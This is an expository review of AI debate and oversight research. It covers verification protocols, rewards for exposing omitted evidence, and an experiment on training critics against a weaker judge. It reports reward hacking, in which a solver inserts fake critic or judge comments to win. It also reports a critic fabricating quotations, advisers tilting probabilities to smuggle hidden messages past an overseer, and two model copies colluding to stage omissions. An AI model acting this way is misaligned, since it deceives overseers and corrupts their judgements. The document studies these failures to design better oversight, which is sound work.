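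### Stopping the debate to challenge one step

Barnes and colleagues were unsure what a judge should conclude from an objection that a debater concedes or that nobody raises. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives exact rules. In the simplest version, an adviser writes out every step of its work, the rival names one step it thinks is wrong, and the overseer checks only that step. The adviser wins if the step is correct; otherwise the rival wins. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because honest advisers do little more work than the task itself requires, and the overseer does far less.

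Many steps depend on human judgement, and people disagree. The full protocol allows for this by having the adviser predict how people would judge. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell the adviser to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The adviser states how likely a human rater is to answer "yes" at this step. For instance, it might give a probability of 3/4 that a rater would call a particular study clearly flawed.
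2. The two sides draw a random number together. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the adviser records "yes". Neither side can steer the result, because one truly random number is enough to make the sum random.
3. The rival decides whether to stop the debate. If it doesn't, the adviser goes on to the next step.
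4. If the rival stops the debate, the overseer puts that one question to human raters many times. The adviser wins the whole debate if the share who say "yes" is close enough to its stated probability. Otherwise, the rival wins.

If the rival never stops the debate, the last recorded answer becomes the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest adviser defending a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the rival does, and that an honest rival does equally well against a false claim. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

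The number of ratings the proof requires doesn't depend on how long the work is, but it is very large. If shifting the probability of "yes" on every judgement by one percentage point shifts the final probability by at most one point, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. It also allows a discrepancy of only 1/600. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would have to use much rougher checks.

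The instructions can help expose omissions by making the exclusion of evidence a separate step. If the adviser leaves out a caffeine study, it has to record that it did so and why, and the rival can challenge that record. In the component example, the overseer could tell the adviser to list every entry in the test log and decide whether each one counts. To leave out the fourth test, the adviser would then have to either record the exclusion or submit a list that doesn't match the log. But if the instructions ask only for evidence in favour of approval, the adviser breaks no rule by stopping at the first page.

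The protocol already penalizes a wrong challenge, because the rival loses the whole debate if the step it challenges turns out to be correct. The rival also gets only one challenge, since the debate ends there. It therefore has reason to choose its challenge carefully, and it cannot overwhelm the overseer with forty queries about calibration certificates.

The less likely a rival is to win without a challenge, the less the penalty deters it from making one. A rival that expects to win 60% of the time without a challenge should make one only if it is more than 60% sure of having found an error, while a rival that expects to win 5% of the time should challenge a step that it considers only 6% likely to be wrong. Barnes and colleagues noticed the same incentive in their own rules, where a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that succeeds more than 10% of the time. To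 make false allegations unprofitable, a penalty therefore has to deter even an adviser that is already losing.

Deciding everything on one step can also make the verdict wrong about the component. Suppose the component passed four tests and failed one, and the adviser hid the failure. The rival exposes the omission and wins, so the overseer rejects a component that is 80% likely to be sound. That harshness is useful in training, because the adviser could have won if it had reported the failure. For an actual decision, the overseer should consider the full record, including the failure.

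### When the examiner cannot find the flaw

The rival may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both advisers that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors in a reasonable time. One adviser nevertheless claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says none contains a factor. The rival knows this is false for at least one range but cannot tell which. When it picks one, the adviser divides that range again.

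Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the adviser doesn't know where the factors are either. Questions can bring out only what the adviser knows or will say about its own claims. The same problem can arise with an omission. The exposer might know from accident records that a summary of 10,000 test logs must be missing some failures, but not know which logs contain them. If the adviser skimmed the logs, its copies won't know either.

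Barnes and colleagues held a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes playing both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw, even though she had written the argument herself.

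The protocol in which the rival may stop the debate avoids the problem by making the adviser write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. Their newer protocol avoids this by no longer requiring the rival to find the flaw. The adviser divides its argument into smaller claims, and the rival only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The adviser must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and its reward depends on how far off the estimate is.

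Suppose the adviser makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The rival gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The adviser will probably pick a true one, so the rival's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the adviser divides that claim into ten more and hides another flaw, the next error is about one point. Confusing the rival therefore gains the adviser very little. However, the method also rejects some correct arguments, because it cannot distinguish a sound argument that depends delicately on every step from an obfuscated one. An earlier version of the proof defined this delicacy incorrectly, and three of its authors corrected the definition.

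*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method for the same class of problems. The adviser loses if the rival shows that its argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the rival picks one of the argument's claims at random and the debate continues there. Suppose the overseer will accept a statistical assumption if more than half of the correct, published papers support it, and the adviser says that two-thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as supporting it. A random pick from the two-thirds therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false claim, and ten independent picks have at least a 94% chance of finding one or more.

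If the adviser says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and checking ten of the 50 would find it only 20% of the time. The rival can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the adviser then loses unless it has found support that is less sensitive. Li and colleagues prove that honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The previous protocol guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy has some counter-strategy, which might depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways. They also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems. The work needed to catch a lie still multiplies with each level of argument. If a lie passes through three levels and the rival has a 1/4 chance of following it at each, one debate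 catches it with probability 1/64.

Sampling finds false claims on the adviser's list but doesn't detect papers missing from it. Suppose only 40 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The adviser lists those 40 together with 20 that don't, and accurately reports that two-thirds of the listed papers support it. The rival could check all 40 supporting papers and find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that a person can easily verify whether the adviser divided up the question validly. In practice, somebody has to know that there are 99 papers, so the exposer's best question is again how many papers there were.

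### A correct verdict from selected truths

An adviser can also mislead the overseer on a matter that the verdict doesn't cover. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The adviser correctly argues that it is, but also wants the overseer to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The adviser can win with evidence that points towards poor maintenance, without claiming that maintenance was the cause. A rival who argues that the bridge is safe has little reason to mention that overloaded lorries also damaged it, since that would be further evidence that it is unsafe.

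Their formal result applies to the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and concerns advisers who pass on hidden information by tilting their stated probabilities. If each tilt is smaller than a quarter of the discrepancy the overseer tolerates, an honest rival will hardly ever have grounds to stop the debate. The adviser's chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the work itself leads to "yes". Larger tilts carry more information but make the rival more likely to stop the debate and win.

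The information grows with the square of the tilt and with the number of steps until the hidden message is complete, so small tilts need long debates. With the tolerance of 1/600 from the earlier calculation and judgements that are each close to even, conveying the answer to one yes-or-no question would take on the order of two million steps. A practical protocol with a looser tolerance would allow larger tilts, so the message would need fewer steps.

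To counter this, Holland and colleagues also let the rival stop the debate by alleging that the adviser's reports have tilted in one direction over a recent run of steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. The overseer samples every step in that run and averages the differences between the samples and the reports, so that random errors tend to cancel while a steady tilt remains. Over a run of W steps, the tolerated average difference is the single-step tolerance divided by √W. An adviser with a true claim and no tilt still wins at least 3/5 of the time. One whose tilt is at least four times the tolerated average wins at most 1/150 of the time.

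This check requires long runs. A run has to include 256 steps before that guarantee covers tilts as small as a quarter of the single-step tolerance. Tilts smaller than that had almost no effect on who won. Making the check ten times more sensitive takes a run 100 times as long, and the overseer has to sample all of it. The advisers' work at each step stays the same.

The check also leaves the bridge adviser free to choose its evidence, because it tests only whether reports are accurate, and every report about poor maintenance may be accurate. In another example from Holland and colleagues, a program searches a list for any marked entry. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the program looks in that half slightly more often. Any marked entry it returns is a correct answer, but the half that entry comes from also gives the overseer a hint about where most of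 the marked entries are, which the task did not require.

A direct question can uncover this kind of selection if the exposer thinks to ask it. When asked "What other causes of damage did you find?", the bridge adviser has the same choices as when asked about the number of tests. But the answer won't help a rival that is rewarded only for the verdict, so that rival has no reason to ask. An exposure reward could give it a reason if the overseer counts the cause of the damage as material.

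## How should the reward for an exposure be calculated?

The simplest exposure reward is a flat sum, say $100 for every omission the overseer upholds. The exposer in the component example would then earn $200 for the two failures. But it would also earn $100 for a missing calibration certificate that makes no difference. And if each failed test produced six sensor readings, it could report all twelve readings as separate omissions and earn $1,200. The overseer still has to decide what counts as one omission and whether it matters.

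The overseer could instead pay only when an exposure changes the decision. Exposing the certificate would then earn nothing, but so would exposing the first failure, because the overseer still approves the component at 2/3. If two exposers each found one failure, the one who reported second would get the whole reward. A fixed reward would also be the same for a drop from 51% to 49% as for a drop from 8/9 to 1/3.

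*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) measures a change of decision by its value to the decision-maker. Suppose the overseer gains $600 by approving a sound component, loses $600 by approving a defective one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting either. On the full record, approval would lose $200 on average, so the news that prevents it is worth $200. Lowering the probability that the component is sound from 51% to 49% is worth only $12. Rewarding exposures by this value is more sensible than paying a fixed sum, though the first failure still earns nothing.

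If the overseer paid for how far its belief moves, it would reward both failures, since the first lowers the probability that the component is sound by 22 percentage points and the second by 33. Alternatively, the overseer can wait until it learns whether the component was sound and pay for the improvement in its forecast. Under this log-score rule, the overseer divides the probability it gave to the truth after the exposure by the probability it gave before, and pays the natural logarithm of the result.

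If the component is defective, exposing the first failure raises the probability of the truth from 1/9 to 1/3 and earns ln 3, or 1.10. Exposing the second raises it from 1/3 to 2/3 and earns ln 2, or 0.69. If the component is sound, exposing both lowers the probability of the truth from 8/9 to 1/3, and the exposer loses 0.98. On the full record, the correct probability that the component is sound is 1/3, so exposing both earns 2/3 × 1.79 − 1/3 × 0.98 = 0.87 on average.

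| What the exposer reports | Flat sum | Fixed sum if the decision changes | Belief movement | Log score if defective | Log score if sound | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $100 | $0 | 0.22 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0.64 |
| Second failure | $100 | $100 | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.23 |
| Both failures | $200 | $100 | 0.56 | 1.79 | −0.98 | 0.87 |
| Irrelevant certificate | $100 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
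| Invented failure that the overseer believes | $100 | $0 | 0.22 | 1.10 | −0.29 | −0.13 |

The averages for the real failures use the correct belief of 1/3. The last row is for a case where the component passed every test it underwent and the correct belief was 8/9. Of the four rules, only the log-score rule makes this lie lose reward on average.

### Paying for a change of mind

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training an AI adversary by rewarding it for changing beliefs. A second model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. The adversary then writes an argument meant to move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The predictor revises its estimate and the adversary tries again until the predictions settle. The developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

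The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. Suppose a share pays $1 if the component is defective and costs 11 cents, matching the overseer's 11% belief that it is. A trader who holds the two failed tests can buy the share and then publish the tests, which raises the share's value to 67 cents. The price can settle only when nobody has unpublished evidence that would move it, so a stable price suggests that no important omissions remain. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models, which trade claims at prices posted by an automated market maker.

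Hubinger's proposal resembles an earlier one by Katja Grace, who suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would fail because the liar could earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger tries to avoid this by making the adversary myopic, so that it optimizes only its reward for the current step and gains nothing by saving information for later. Developers would have to check that training had produced such an adversary.

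Splitting a disclosure increases the reward only when the evidence points both ways. The two failures move the belief by 56 points whether the exposer reports them together or separately. But suppose the exposer commits to revealing the second page of the log before reading it, and the overseer takes the first page at face value. If the exposer reveals both results at once, the belief moves by 10.9 points on average. If it reveals them one at a time, the movements add up to an average of 15.9 points, so the overseer pays 46% more for the same page. The total is higher because a pass followed by a failure moves the belief up and then down again, and the exposer is paid for both movements.

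Frankel and Kamenica show that changing the formula can solve this without making the seller myopic. To give a seller of information no reason to delay or divide it, the payment must be zero when the belief doesn't change, it must never be negative, and the expected total must not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. The squared distance between two beliefs meets the condition about order, but the distance itself doesn't. With the squared distance, the seller is indifferent about timing. Any formula that strictly rewarded promptness for some evidence would reward delay for other evidence.

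Squaring the distance does not prevent lies, however, because Frankel and Kamenica assume that the buyer can verify the information. An exposer that invents a failure moves the overseer's belief from 8/9 to 2/3 and earns 0.22 squared, or 0.049. If it then proves that the failure was fake, the belief returns to 8/9 and it earns another 0.049.

Hubinger anticipates this by letting the adversary cross-examine a saved copy of itself from the previous step, with a large reward for exposing its own earlier lie. The predictor should learn that lies are always exposed, so that a lie no longer changes its estimate and earns nothing. That seems reasonable for a made-up entry in a log anyone can open, but much less so for a lie nobody can check. A commenter on the proposal points out that the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to recognise the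 better of two arguments.

### Paying for a better forecast

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) uses log scores to pay experts for explaining their beliefs. The experts report in turn to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report. When the outcome is known, each expert earns the improvement in the supervisor's log score, multiplied by a rate that the organiser sets. The supervisor also earns a log score, and so does best by forecasting honestly.

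Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the exposer gains nothing by splitting a disclosure. Suppose the exposer releases the first failure in two parts, with the first part lowering the probability that the component is sound from 8/9 to 4/5 and the second lowering it to 2/3. If the component is defective, the exposer earns ln 1.8 for the first part and ln 1.67 for the second, or 0.59 and 0.51, which again add up to 1.10. An irrelevant certificate leaves the probability unchanged and earns ln 1, which is zero. A lie followed by a retraction also earns zero.

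The average of 0.87 also measures how useful the news is for making decisions. Frankel and Kamenica show that the expected log score equals the total value of the news across many possible decisions with different cutoffs, with the most weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1. For example, one owner might approve the component if it is more than 50% likely to be sound, while another needs 75% to skip an extra inspection. The first failure changes only the second owner's decision. The log-score rule therefore suits an overseer who doesn't know what else the answer will be used for. An overseer with only one decision to make may be rewarding the first failure too much.

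The rate has to cover the cost of searching. If neither adviser has read the second page, reading and revealing it improves the log score by about 0.087 on average. If reading it costs $10, the rate must exceed about $116 per unit of improvement. At that rate, exposing the two failures earns about $100 on average. With a verdict reward of $100, the same page was worth at most $5.44 to the rival.

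Srinivasan and colleagues found that experts would not reveal their evidence if they were rewarded only for their forecasts. If the supervisor trusts the experts, an expert who just says "1/3" earns as much as one who also explains why, and explaining takes work. The supervisor therefore has to commit to ignoring any report without reasons. Similarly, the overseer shouldn't pay an exposure reward for a warning that "something is missing", even if it proves accurate, unless the exposer shows the missing evidence.

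Even then, the log-score rule rewards an accurate forecast more directly than honest evidence. Suppose a rumour leads the exposer to think the component is probably defective, but it cannot prove the rumour. It invents a failed test, and the overseer believes it and raises the probability of a defect from 1/9 to 1/3. The exposer profits on average if the true chance of a defect is above 21%. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their model, where experts can give false reasons if those reasons lead the supervisor to the right number. They suggest also paying each expert according to the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts. A false reason then reduces the expert's reward, because it misleads later experts about which information they share with earlier ones.

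Some researchers also reward AI critics only for improvement. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer mathematics problems and three critics to read those answers and give their own. A critic's training signal is its reward minus a baseline that depends on how many of the first three answers were right. Apart from a small adjustment for length, a correct critic scores 2 if all three were wrong and 0 if all three were right, while an incorrect critic scores 0 and −2 in those two cases.

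The critic cannot change the baseline, so being right is always worth two points more than being wrong. The baseline mainly changes which problems training emphasises. Average accuracy rose modestly, from 39.9% to 41.9%, and the critics improved on the earlier answers more often than any other tested model's critics did. However, the critics worked cooperatively, supplying better answers, and the experiment did not test whether they would expose a rival's omissions.

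### When nobody learns the truth

Calculating a reward with the log-score rule requires knowing whether the component was sound. If the overseer rejects the component and scraps it, nobody finds out, so the rule can't be used to reward an exposer for getting it rejected. Developers training AI advisers can use past cases with known answers, but an overseer making new decisions needs another way to calculate the reward.

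One option is to learn the truth about a random sample. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters may have reason to misreport if a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, and that choosing partly at random can restore the incentive to be honest. The overseer might take apart one in twenty rejected components, chosen at random, and multiply the payment for it by twenty. The average payment stays the same, but the exposer of the two failures receives nothing 95% of the time, and otherwise gains 35.8 or loses 19.6. Such swings would make training noisier, though AI advisers may not mind them.

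The overseer can also use a later judgement in place of the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a version in which the process has a small, fixed chance of ending after each report, and the overseer's belief when it ends is treated as the answer. An expert who misleads the overseer must expect others to correct the record before then. If the overseer eventually sees the whole log and settles on 1/3, the exposer earns 0.87, the same as its average reward if the truth came out.

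With only two advisers, there may be nobody left to make the correction. If the overseer never discovers that the exposer invented a failure, its final belief stays at 2/3 and the exposer earns 0.17. If it discovers the lie, the belief returns to 8/9 and the exposer loses 0.13. Lying therefore has a positive expected reward unless the overseer discovers the lie more than 57% of the time, so the later judgement must come from someone with better access to the evidence than the overseer had at first.

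Letting the advisers' own reports settle the payment is riskier still. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) describe a website that pays customers for reviewing a plumber if their review matches another customer's. A match on "good" pays $1.54 and a match on "bad" pays $2.62. If everyone else is honest, a customer does best by being honest too, and earns about $1.40 on average. But if all the customers agree to say "bad" however the plumber does, each earns $2.62. Jurca and Faltings reduce the problem by comparing each review with at least four others and paying most when all but one agree, since even good plumbers sometimes disappoint.

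Honest exposers can also lose under the log-score rule. The two failures are real, but there is a 1/3 chance that the component is sound, in which case the exposer owes 0.98. *Evidence Markets* (2026), which adapts log-score payments to submitted evidence, accepts that traders can lose money, as in any market with risk. Paying zero instead of a negative amount would spare exposers these losses, but the invented failure would then earn 0.12 on average instead of losing 0.13. In training, a negative score costs nobody any money, so this problem applies mainly to exposers who are people or companies.

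### Speaking first and waiting

The two failures are equally strong evidence, but revealing the first earns an average of 0.64 and revealing the second only 0.23. If two exposers each hold one failure, this difference encourages them to speak quickly. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyses a game with log-score payments in which Alice can speak first and third and Bob can speak second. If their evidence overlaps, so that each piece is worth less once the other is known, no strategy earns Alice more than revealing hers immediately. Test results that are independent given the component's condition overlap in this way.

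Some evidence is useful only in combination. Suppose one file records the missing results as X or Y, and another explains which letter means failure. Whoever reveals the first file earns nothing because the overseer cannot interpret it alone, and whoever reveals the second collects the whole reward, whichever order the files come in. In the game with Alice and Bob, Alice therefore waits until her last turn. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that when evidence is strongly complementary in this sense, traders hold it back for as long as they can in every equilibrium. If revealing a file takes any effort, an exposer who expects to go first may never reveal it. The overseer could avoid this by collecting sealed allegations and paying for related ones jointly, but it would have to decide how to divide the money.

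A single exposer may also have reason to wait. If it shows the overseer the entire log before the other adviser reports, the overseer's probability estimate moves from 1/2 to 1/3 and the exposer earns about 0.06 on average. If it waits until the adviser has misled the overseer into an estimate of 8/9, it earns 0.87 for the correction. It would earn nothing for privately telling the adviser about the missing page before the report went out, although that would be the most helpful option.

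### Advisers who also care about the verdict

So far the exposer has cared only about the exposure reward, but in a debate it also wants to win. Suppose the exposer is arguing for rejection, winning is worth $100, and the correct belief is that the component has a 51% chance of being sound. The exposer could win by exaggerating an omission enough to push the overseer's belief to 49%. The exaggeration lowers the expected log score by only 0.0008, so the overseer would have to pay $125,000 per unit of log score to make it unprofitable. At that rate, honestly exposing the two failures in the original example would earn about $108,000. The necessary rate grows without limit as the correct belief approaches the cutoff.

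Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that this problem extends beyond log scores. If advisers have a stake in a decision and the decision depends at all on what they report, no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation in every case. They also show that, for some beliefs the advisers might hold, the decision will miss the intended one by at least the ratio of the stakes to the budget, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the decision is to the reports, so doubling the budget halves this minimum.

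In an example from Wüthrich and colleagues, a city asks experts about the risk of a hurricane and spends an amount on flood barriers proportional to their average answer. Some experts own land near the proposed barriers, and others have ties to builders. The distortion is proportional to the square of how steeply spending rises with the forecast, divided by the number of experts. The city can reduce it by consulting more experts, but each then earns less for careful work. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment that nearly achieves the minimum distortion for a family of such decisions. It concentrates the reward where the decision responds most to the forecast.

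When approval depends on a cutoff, a tiny change in belief can reverse the decision. The overseer could make the decision less sensitive by approving doubtful components for light duty only, so that a small exaggeration would gain the exposer only a little. It could also compensate the advisers for their stakes in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that paying experts for what they lose when someone else's forecast changes the decision removes their reason to misreport, but that this can be expensive.

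Developers training AI advisers have an easier option. They set the verdict reward themselves, so they can make it small compared with the exposure reward. But the verdict reward is what leads advisers to reveal damaging evidence when there is no exposure reward. It would make sense to keep the verdict reward large where both advisers can easily read the same records, and to shift weight towards the exposure reward where searching takes a lot of effort and somebody can check the outcome.

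### Who should pay?

If the overseer pays for exposures, two advisers can create omissions to collect the payment. Suppose the log-score rate is $100 per unit. An adviser who reports all five tests leaves its rival nothing to expose. If the adviser instead hides the two failures and its rival pretends to discover them, the rival earns $87 on average, which the two can share. The adviser arguing for approval loses nothing, since the full record would have led to rejection anyway. The overseer still ends up with the correct belief, so the log-score rule doesn't reveal the scheme.

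*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) describes a similar kind of cooperation. Alice and Bob trade in a market on the result of a vote in which they both take part. If Alice pushed the price all the way to her preferred result, she would leave Bob no profit for supporting it. In the collusive equilibrium she stops early, at 80% under a log-score rule, so that Bob can profit by moving the price the rest of the way and voting with her. They need no explicit agreement, because Bob can see from the price how much profit Alice has left him. An adviser could likewise leave an omission that its rival can easily expose for a reward.

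Jurca and Faltings regard collusion as impossible to prevent when all participants work together and can share their payments, as when one person controls every account. Two advisers that are copies of the same model might be in that position, especially if training rewards the model for both copies' combined score. Training each copy only on its own score would help, as would using different models, but in either case the two advisers could still earn the $87 together.

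If the adviser who hid the failures pays the exposer's $87 reward, the two advisers together gain nothing by staging the omission. If the overseer instead charges that adviser $100 and still gives the exposer $87, the pair loses $13 on each staged omission.

Prediction markets have a version of this built in. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes how each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the organiser pays only for the final one. For the component, this means also scoring the approving adviser for moving the overseer's estimate from 1/2 to 8/9.

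| Log-score payment | If defective | If sound | Average at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving adviser, from 1/2 to 8/9 | −1.50 | 0.58 | −0.81 |
| Exposer, from 8/9 to 1/3 | 1.79 | −0.98 | 0.87 |
| Both advisers together | 0.29 | −0.41 | 0.06 |

The two advisers together earn an average of 0.06 however they divide the evidence, because their total depends only on the overseer's initial and final beliefs. They would earn the same total if the approving adviser reported all five tests at the start. The exposer still receives its full 0.87, but most of it now comes from the adviser who caused the error.

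Because the omitting adviser pays even for pages it merely overlooked, it has a good reason to search. But penalizing honest oversights also gives it a reason to report everything, even every calibration certificate. An overseer can avoid this by paying the exposer from its own funds, but it then needs another way to stop advisers from staging omissions.

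## What do AI critics learn when they are rewarded for finding fault?

No experiment seems to have tested an exposure reward directly. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found none that rewarded an AI for showing a judge evidence that a rival had left out, though one may have appeared elsewhere. In most existing experiments, a critic does well by convincing a judge that an answer is wrong, which is a verdict reward for a critic that always argues for rejection. The judge can usually see the whole answer, so the critic looks for flaws in it, whereas an exposer would have to find evidence that was left out.

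The experiments are still informative because an exposure reward would create a similar incentive. A critic is rewarded whenever the judge believes its objection, true or false, and an AI rewarded for exposing omitted evidence would be too, unless somebody checked its claims.

Early work on AI critics touched on omissions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which models criticised summaries of texts, pointing out important missing information as well as inaccuracies. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which criticised code written by other models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite both projects as evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws, but add that critics can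 hallucinate problems. A critic that objects more readily will catch more real faults but also invent more false ones.

### A critic trained against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on training a critic. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model is rewarded according to another model's judgement. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task properly, usually by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

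The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to write solutions to competition mathematics problems, as the solver, and to argue against those solutions, as the critic. In either role, it could reason privately before writing. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers did not train the judge during the experiment.

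After reading the problem, the solution and the critique, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

The comparison was a solver trained with the same judge but no critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

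One of these solutions concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, the eighth is already typed by lunchtime, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver counted only the 128 orders in which the ninth letter is typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter might arrive later in the afternoon or might already have been typed. The solver also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", Bob being the critic's name in the full experiment, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

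With a real critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% on problems held back from training, compared with 72.6% without one. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain less important than the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. That matters because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

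The comparison uses three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and only one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate how confident they can be that the critic raised the peak, because the calculations treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability is the more convincing result, though so far they have shown it only in mathematics.

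### What the critic learned to say

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its most successful tactic was to point out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that the expression could never equal that value, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge agreed, correctly, since the true minimum is about 15.97.

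The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

In most runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. In others, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic ended up behaving the same way under either instruction because of how it was rewarded. It gets nothing for confirming a correct solution and so helping the solver win all eight votes, but gets 0.125 for a quibble that wins one vote. By the same logic, instructing an exposer to allege only material omissions will have little lasting effect if it is also rewarded for alleging immaterial ones.

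The critic became much less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written reasoning to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. It also used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections mostly concerned simple copying mistakes.

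A judge can detect an invented quotation by checking the solution, which it has. To check a claim that the component failed a third test, the overseer needs the test log, which it may not have. If a weak judge fails to catch an invented quotation, an overseer without help is even less likely to catch a false claim that evidence was left out.

Letting the solver reply made the weak judge more reliable. The judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. But the solver also began writing in capitals and accusing the critic. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, allowing a reply made no difference.

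In the main experiment, the critic stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training. To find out whether it had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

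Of the rewards in these experiments, that second one is the closest to the log-score rule, which rewards an exposer for moving the overseer towards the truth. The slow learning suggests that such a reward has a practical drawback, because the critic learns little from it if the judge seldom responds to good evidence. A reward for persuading the judge of anything favourable gives the critic more ways to succeed, including bluffing. This was a side experiment, though, and the critic might have learned more with a judge that weighed evidence better.

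### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed during training. A solver that loses no matter what it writes gets no useful signal about which answers are right.

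The researchers responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The limit did not apply to private reasoning, so the critic could still search for flaws at length. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

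The word limit can also keep out good arguments. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are too subtle to explain in so few words, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge may miss flaws as a result. An exposer could quote two failed tests from a log in 20 words, but might need several hundred to explain why a missing study undermines a statistical analysis. A tight limit would exclude that explanation along with any padding.

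Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. They see some benefit in this because it pushes the solver to produce a very convincing solution. But they conclude that the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws looked like judge hacking. In the experiment, adding a critic stopped the solver from exploiting the judge but gave the critic a chance to do so.

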